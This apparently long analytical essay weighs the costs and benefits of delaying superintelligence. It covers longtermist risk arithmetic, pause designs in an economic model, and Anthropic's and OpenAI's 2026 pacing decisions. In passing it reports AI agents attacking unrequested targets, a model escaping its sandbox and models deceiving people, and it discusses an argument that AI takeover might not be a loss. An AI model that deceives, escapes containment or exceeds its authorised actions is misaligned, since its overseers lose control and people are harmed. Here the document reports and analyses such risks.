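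He doubts three reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. One is that humanity will become wiser. For example, countries might learn to act together. But even a country with only 5% of the world's people would value safety just twenty times as much if it cared about everyone instead of only its own citizens, and he thinks that is far too little. Another reason is that people will spread to other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. A superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably also overcome a few colonists on Mars.

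The third reason is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as in the existential risk Kuznets curve. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that an early version treated consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the pessimists mainly fear new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version avoids this objection by making risk depend on technology. Thorstad also objects that governments may spend much less on safety than they should, because each country would rather leave the cost to others.

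Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. This reason matters most for a decision about superintelligence, since a successful launch might reduce the danger within decades. Someone who relies on this argument has to believe that the system is dangerous enough to delay, yet could keep humanity safe for many thousands of years if the launch went well. These beliefs are compatible, but the second is also a reason not to wait too long.

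The expected future can be long even if the danger probably won't pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after the launch. The expected future is then about 104 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. On the assumptions of the earlier delay table, a year's delay would have to remove only about 0.03 percentage points of launch risk to be worthwhile. A model with one fixed risk can therefore make the future look much less valuable than it is to someone unsure of the risk.

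### Three errors in the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists often overstate the value of reducing risk, even if we accept their moral views. His first example comes from a 2013 paper in which Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any given time for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total. Lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point then seems to save 100 million lives.

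That calculation uses the cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the billion years. If the risk per century were constant, it would have to stay below about 1.8 in a million for humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving all ten million centuries. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times as high. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk could therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, lasting far longer than anyone alive can control.

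The second error is to ignore other dangers. The researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable estimate of that risk, the programme would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. But people saved from a pandemic may still die in some other catastrophe. If humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme also makes only the present century safer, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. With a total risk of 1% a century, it is no more than $50, so the size of this correction depends on how high one thinks the total risk is.

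The third error is to assume that humanity will fill the space available to it. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and many countries are well below the two or so needed to keep a population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projections Thorstad cites, calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate was 100 trillion. With 30 billion future lives, extinction risk would have to fall by about 1 in 24,000, instead of 1 in 80 million, to make up for the cures and saved hours lost in the earlier example.

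Geruso and Spears's projection is a useful correction to the habit of assuming that Earth will stay full of people for a million years. It is a weaker guide to a world with superintelligence, which might produce digital minds, extend lives by centuries or change how people raise children. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population estimates because so many questions about them remain open. He doubts that technology will reverse the decline in births, because washing machines and disposable nappies did not, but these are much smaller changes than a superintelligence might bring.

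He also changes the speed of settlement in Tarsney's model. If colonists took a thousand years to fill each new planet before travelling another five light-years, humanity would spread at only 0.5% of the speed of light. Preventing extinction would then do more good than public health work only if the yearly risk were below 0.00145%, about a ninth of Tarsney's threshold.

### Very small probabilities of vast value

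Tarsney does not think his thresholds settle the matter, because nobody knows r, the rate of events that would erase the donor's influence. He therefore asks what follows from giving more favourable possibilities a small probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity eventually settles other star systems, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that, if it does, such events happen no more than once in a million years on average. The one-in-a-million chance of both is enough to make extinction work about 47 times as valuable as public health. If Tarsney also allows tiny chances of very fast travel and vast numbers of digital minds, extinction work becomes at least 160 billion times as valuable.

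People disagree enormously about how likely outcomes in the distant future are. One anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the probability of the most ambitious kind of space settlement might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers this overconfident, but admits his own figures are partly subjective.

Many philosophers find it disturbing that such remote possibilities could decide what people should do, a problem they call fanaticism. If a stranger promises to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives in return for your wallet, you would presumably refuse. But if you think there is a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance that the promise is genuine, the expected number of lives saved is 10⁵⁰. If you acted on that number, anyone who described a large enough benefit could control every decision you make. Governments would have the same difficulty if their AI policy depended on whether some exotic future had a probability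 of 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻²⁰, since nobody can tell such probabilities apart.

Others defend acting on expected value even when the chance of success is tiny, and Tarsney cites Hayden Wilkinson's reply to these worries. One argument proceeds in small steps, like the argument about headaches and death. Saving ten million people with a 99% chance seems better than saving one million for certain. Cutting the chance by another 1% of its value to save ten times as many people also seems better. After 3,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is less than 1 in 10 trillion. Anyone who rejects this final gamble must either reject one of the steps or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

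Ignoring every probability below some cut-off is also a problem, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose people ignore risks smaller than 1 in a million. A million companies could then each add a 1-in-2-million risk of extinction without anyone objecting, although together they would create a risk of about 39%.

Tarsney tests for fanaticism by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some probability, and seeing how much must be removed before the other option looks better. For his $1 million donor, removing outcomes with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough. On more optimistic assumptions, the probability removed might have to be 10⁻⁸ or more. Under his theory, which sometimes lets people ignore tiny probabilities, cases like the donor's are borderline.

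The worry is much weaker when the stated risk is several per cent. Suppose releasing a system now carries a 10% risk of extinction and waiting a year lowers it to 9%. Removing the worst 5% of outcomes from each option still leaves some risk of extinction in both, and the advantage of waiting disappears only after removing the worst 10%. Few people would call it fanatical to worry about a 1-in-10 chance of dying. The case for waiting also doesn't depend on digital minds or distant galaxies, since the expected future of 99 centuries in the earlier table assumes only today's population.

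The worry returns if the delay would barely reduce the risk. A 10% launch risk is no reason to wait when a year of safety work would remove only a billionth of it. Someone who still preferred to wait would have to assume that the future is enormous and be confident that the tiny improvement is real.

### If AI successors also have valuable lives

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the standard longtermist case for delay depends on more than utilitarianism, even if all its probabilities are correct. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to build a future civilisation, but an AI that took power from humans, or killed them, might build one itself. If that civilisation's members had good lives, a utilitarian who cares about well-being regardless of species would not count the whole future as lost.

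Barnett compares this to the way each generation dies and another takes its place. He agrees that it would be terrible for everyone now alive to be killed. But he thinks people who call the end of humanity uniquely bad often care about the survival of the human species for its own sake. He accepts that a utilitarian could still support delay by arguing that AI systems will not be conscious, or that misaligned AI will cause immense suffering, but he complains that supporters of delay rarely give evidence for such claims.

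In the discussion that followed, critics answered that AI systems would probably not care about what humans value, whereas children share many of their parents' values. Barnett replied that people will train these systems on human data, so their values will not be arbitrary. Neither side had direct evidence about what a superintelligence would value or whether it would have experiences.

How much would be lost in an AI takeover depends on how good an AI-run future would be on average. If that future were equally likely to be as valuable as a human one or worth nothing, a takeover would destroy half the expected value of the future. A delay would then have to remove about twice as much takeover risk to be worthwhile as it would if a takeover destroyed all that value, which makes little difference if the future is very long. The longtermist case for delay disappears only if an AI-run future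 would be about as valuable as a human one on average, and it reverses if the AI-run future would be better.

One commenter argued that this uncertainty is a reason to wait, because losing a few years of benefits is a small loss compared with the chance of avoiding a disastrous future or securing a much better one, whether for humans or digital minds. Barnett asked why delay should be the default, since AI might develop better values than people have and waiting could entrench the worse human values. He also thought it unwise to commit to a pause based on a 51% to 49% advantage that the next piece of evidence might reverse.

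Barnett is right that ignorance alone does not favour delay, but waiting is the easier mistake to correct. If people wait and then discover that AI successors would have wonderful lives, they can still create them, but they may be unable to undo a takeover by a superintelligence that turns out to have no experiences at all. That difference favours waiting only if researchers can learn something useful about AI minds in the meantime and the delay does not become permanent.

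### When clear benefits compete with uncertain ones

Barnett's second argument starts from the same uncertainty. He cares about both people now alive and the long-term good of all sentient beings. He thinks faster AI would clearly help the first group, while its effects on the very distant future are too uncertain to favour either choice. He therefore bases his decision on the clearer benefit and supports faster development, provided that developers take adequate safety measures.

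To illustrate the harm of waiting, he supposes that a ten-year pause would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during those years, and he assumes that AI-enabled medicine could have saved them. For people now alive, that loss is much worse than a one-percentage-point risk of death. A commenter accepted that a pause would be a mistake if it reduced the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives had no value, but expected it to reduce the risk by notably more.

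Barnett's conclusion follows if distant effects cancel out. But people can be unsure how large an effect is and still have some idea whether it is good or bad. Someone who doesn't know whether humanity will last a thousand years or a million, for example, can still be fairly confident that extinction would be a loss.

The near-term benefits are also less clear than the argument requires. Nobody has measured how many deaths a superintelligence would prevent or how likely it would be to kill everyone. Both estimates are about what an unprecedented system would do soon after its release, so doubts about forecasting the next million years are no reason to trust the hopeful estimate more than the frightening one.

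## What different kinds of delay give up, and who has to agree

The calculations so far assume that nobody gets the new system during a delay. In practice, a developer can delay in several ways. It can start work on its next model later, finish a model and hold it back, give safety researchers computing power that customers would have used, or withdraw tools that people already rely on. Each may gain time, but users lose far more from some than from others.

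### Four ways to wait

Slowing research on stronger models takes nothing away from anyone today. A nurse who uses a chatbot to write up her notes keeps using it, and loses only the improvement she would have had some months later. If the developer holds back a better model it has already finished, she misses that improvement now but keeps the old version. If the developer moves chips from customers to safety research, her chatbot gets slower or she reaches her daily limit sooner. If it withdraws the chatbot, she goes back to writing the notes herself.

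The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives a rough size for each loss. In March 2026 the average American user valued a month of AI at $124.50, which was $26.50 more than eight months earlier. A generous assumption is that one new model would bring another increase of that size. The estimates below are for 115 million American users over six weeks. The third row assumes that the value of a service grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so 10% less power means about 5% less value.

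| Kind of delay | What users lose | Rough loss over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting research on the next model six weeks late | Up to six weeks of its improvements, at a later date | Up to $4.2 billion |
| Holding back a finished model | Six weeks of its improvements, now | $4.2 billion |
| Moving a tenth of customers' computing power to safety work | Some speed and capacity | $1 billion |
| Withdrawing all the tools | Everything they use now | $19.8 billion |

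These sums leave out medicine. More people may die if a developer holds back a finished model that could speed up the search for a cancer drug, unless the developer lets some medical researchers use it under supervision. A developer that delays training has no model to offer them yet.

### Anthropic's delays in autumn 2026

Anthropic used several kinds of delay at once. It postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, while smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use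 of one. Amodei said the pretraining delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

Customers still got new products. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. The company had held back its Mythos model from February to June that year. Amodei later wrote that this delay probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

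The pretraining delay may not have postponed dangerous capabilities by much either. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he says this is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. He is measuring what Anthropic gave up to its competitors, however, rather than how much later the danger arrives.

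If the useful capabilities also arrive only three days late, people lose very little. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay had to reduce extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, so a three-day delay would have to reduce it by about 0.006 points, or 1 in 16,000. Better security might achieve that, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Outsiders also find it hard to check such a delay. Tech Trenches objects that the original November date appears only in Anthropic's own documents, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because Anthropic's share prospectus mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. To make such checks possible, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so they can verify whether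 a company keeps its commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

### Moving computing power from customers to safety

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and safety research. The modeled period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

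A regulator wants to promise that the combined risk from three companies will never exceed about 5% a month, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay could let a rival country catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly researchers learn to make AI safer.

Without any safety knowledge, the danger from just operating the final model would be 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. With all the company's computing power, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 the regulator allows. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, even 30 months would be too short, and no policy could keep both promises.

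Under Gan's main policy, the company gives all its available computing power to safety research for a year and builds no stronger AI during that time. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. It can then follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and safety researchers get the rest. Customers get nothing for the full 30 months.

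Under this policy, the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, it is unknown whether any other policy would work. If research is as productive as assumed, the company can do less. The least demanding version of the policy has 7.5 months of only safety work, after which customers get about 39% of the computing power, compared with 45% at full speed.

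| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | None | None | 75% |
| Safety first, nothing for customers | 0.69 of that | 13% | All | 8% |
| Safety first, nothing for customers | As assumed | 13% | All | 2% |
| Cheapest version | As assumed | 4.1% | About half | 8% |

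The five-year losses look small because services improve so much that the first two years provide only about 7% of the five-year value at full speed. Someone who needs a tutor or legal advice during those two years would still go without.

Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately, but Jones's value of $10 million per life makes a rough conversion possible. Thirty months without chatbots would cost Americans about $430 billion, or $1,250 each, at the value they placed on chatbots in March 2026. For each person, that loss is equivalent to a 1-in-8,000 risk of death. If chatbots had become 100 times as valuable, it would be equivalent to a risk of 1.25 percentage points. The safety-first policy cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. If losing control meant that everyone died, that reduction would be worth far more than the lost services, even if every chatbot were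 shut down for two and a half years.

That conclusion depends on forecasts that may be badly wrong. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, as does the estimate that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40%, which underlies the productivity figure. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause. This requires ordinary safety work to remove 8.3% of all later danger each month, or about 64% a year. In many of his examples, Bostrom assumed that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, which is about a tenth of the productivity Gan assumes and far too little for any policy to keep both promises.

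The starting risk is a less important unknown here than how fast researchers can make AI safer. If all the dangers in the model shrank in proportion, so that full speed carried a 5% risk, the policy with the smallest losses would cut that risk to about 0.3%. Its 7.5-month delay would remove 4.7 percentage points of risk. For people now alive, removing about 0.5 points would be enough to make up for the deaths during the delay.

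### When waiting teaches people something

Waiting can be useful even if nobody makes the technology safer, because people may discover that they should not release it. Gan cites two papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) and one by Gans (2025), on how to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms.

Suppose a finished superintelligence is either harmless or certain to kill everyone, and a year of study would reveal which. As in Bostrom's examples, people can expect 1,400 more years of life after a successful launch and 40 without one. About 0.75% of people die during the year of study. If researchers can only cancel the launch when they find that the system is deadly, the study is worthwhile for people now alive if the chance of a deadly system is at least 19%. If researchers can also repair the system within that year, a chance of about 0.7% is enough.

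The two answers differ so much because cancelling the launch saves each person only 40 ordinary years, while repairing the system gives each person 1,400. Cancelling a deadly launch is worth far more to someone who counts future generations.

People may learn more about an ordinary product by releasing it. A tutoring program might confuse pupils in ways its makers never noticed in tests, but the company can correct it a week later, and the pupils will have lost little. People would have no second chance with a superintelligence that could stop them from switching it off. Developers can also learn in stages, for instance by giving a system to a few hospitals before offering it to everyone, as long as an early failure cannot spread beyond those hospitals.

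If each stage reveals something, the best pace depends on what people find. Gan cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) that supports this. When people don't know how they will learn about a technology's dangers, a speed limit that adapts as evidence comes in gives them the best worst-case guarantee.

### How a pause can backfire

A pause in which nobody learns anything can increase the danger, because existing models run for longer. In Gan's model, rules that leave only 7.7% of computing power for research on stronger models raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. Requiring a company to do its research with 21-month-old models raises the risk by 16.8 points, because this slows development most in the late stages, when the models in use are most dangerous.

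A pause can also start too late. Three-quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three of the 18 months. A pause with the usual amount of safety work, followed by development at its old pace, reduces the risk only if it begins before about month 16. After that, the model already in use is so dangerous that keeping it running during the pause adds more risk than the research removes. Governments that wait for unmistakable evidence of danger could easily miss that date.

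Gan tests Bostrom's case for a late pause by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models. Under these assumptions, a 12-month pause works best if it begins in month nine, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 27%. An immediate pause does almost as well, cutting the risk to 30%.

Bostrom also lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can go wrong. Chip factories keep producing chips during the pause, so when the pause ends, developers have a large stock of unused computing power and can advance very quickly. The AI Futures Project gives a similar warning about international agreements that leave chips idle.

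However, catching up quickly can reduce risk if each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, because developers spend less time running each dangerous model. Under this assumption, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. The benefit could disappear if hurried advances are more dangerous, the same condition under which faster growth raised the risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. Anyone designing a pause therefore needs to decide how fast development may restart.

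Limiting the risk each month may also protect people less than it seems to. A limit of about 5% a month would allow a total risk of 77% over 30 months. The policies in Gan's model have a much lower total risk because their monthly risk stays far below the limit for most of that time. A limit on the total would prevent a company from taking the maximum risk month after month.

### The argument over pacing

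The public debate in late 2026 was mostly about how much time safety work needs. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He still hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

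He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment.

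Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. He says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own.

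People would give up unusually little day to day under a waiting period of this kind, because it restricts only the developer's use of a new model in its own research. The company could still offer the model to customers on the first day. People would lose something later, because the next models would take longer to arrive. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. If the longer wait also delayed superintelligence by 3.5 to 5 months, it would have to reduce extinction risk by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive.

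Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks people will need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Amodei estimates that America's lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so America cannot take that long by itself without losing its lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

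Amodei and Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about how fast researchers can make AI safer, the quantity that matters most in Gan's model. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, as Mowshowitz accepts, but that is limited evidence about systems much more capable than the people who control them.

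Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's calculations, is harsher. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to about 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then give people 84 more days to live. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

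If one company stopped alone while its competitors were only a few months behind, the world might gain only those few months. Supporters of a unilateral stop hope for more because they expect it to alarm the public and persuade other companies to follow. They call the strategy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Its value depends mainly on whether raising awareness works, and no leading developer has yet tried it.

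On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could last indefinitely, so it might permanently give up some of the largest benefits, whereas a waiting period only postpones them.

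The American government has not imposed a slowdown. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress have done little to restrict development. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and might pass a law, though the White House might resist it. The government has been more willing to support monitoring. It agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to his outside evaluators.

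### Who has agreed to the risk

All these proposals leave the decision to companies and governments, although the danger affects everyone. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A company that releases a dangerous AI system resembles this driver, except that it has not asked the people it puts at risk, and nobody knows how likely a disaster is.

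The taxi would be a bad bet even if consent didn't matter, because someone with 40 years left would lose an expected 146 days of life to save five minutes. Häggström acknowledges that superintelligence offers far more than five minutes, so the case for asking permission has to rest on something other than a bad trade.

One reason is that people accept very different levels of risk. Häggström discusses an idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure for his own but says it is well below the current risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. A company that makes this choice alone therefore imposes its risk tolerance on billions of people who may not share it.

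Such a limit also has to cover all releases together. If each new model carried a 2% risk of human extinction, we would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. People who consented to one release would not have consented to the whole series.

In medicine, patients give informed consent individually and can refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule suits technologies that affect everyone. If every person had a veto, one refusal could block almost any large project, and the progress that has made people richer would stop. Without a veto, it would be misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

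The American midterm elections in November 2026 were at most a small step in that direction. Stanton reports the view that voters showed they were "unhappy about AI". But voters may be unhappy about lost jobs or new data centres and still want the medicines that AI might discover. In a survey, more people would probably agree that companies should slow down to make AI safer than would accept a later cure for their own illness. Neither question would establish consent by itself, because each mentions only one side of the choice.

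The main reply to Häggström's argument is that people have not consented to delay either. If superintelligence could save people who would otherwise die during the wait, a government that postpones it makes a life-and-death decision for them. Suppose one of the taxi passengers is having a heart attack and will die unless the car reaches the hospital within five minutes. That passenger may beg the driver to jump while the others beg him to stop, so someone in the car will not have agreed to whatever he does.

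This reply defeats any demand for unanimous consent, since a dying patient could veto delay just as a frightened parent could veto release. But it does not make delay and release morally equal. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. The driver who jumps would be killing healthy passengers, while the patient's illness would be nobody's fault. Someone who judges only by outcomes will ignore this difference and compare the expected deaths on each side.

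Voters who choose to wait can still approve the release later, but they couldn't undo a release that caused human extinction. Amodei lists time for public debate as one benefit of slowing down, and a delay might be the only way to hold a vote before the decision is made.

An American vote would still leave out most of the people who would die in a catastrophe, since the United States has about 4% of the world's population. It would also leave out the people with the most to gain from better medicine, who live in other countries.
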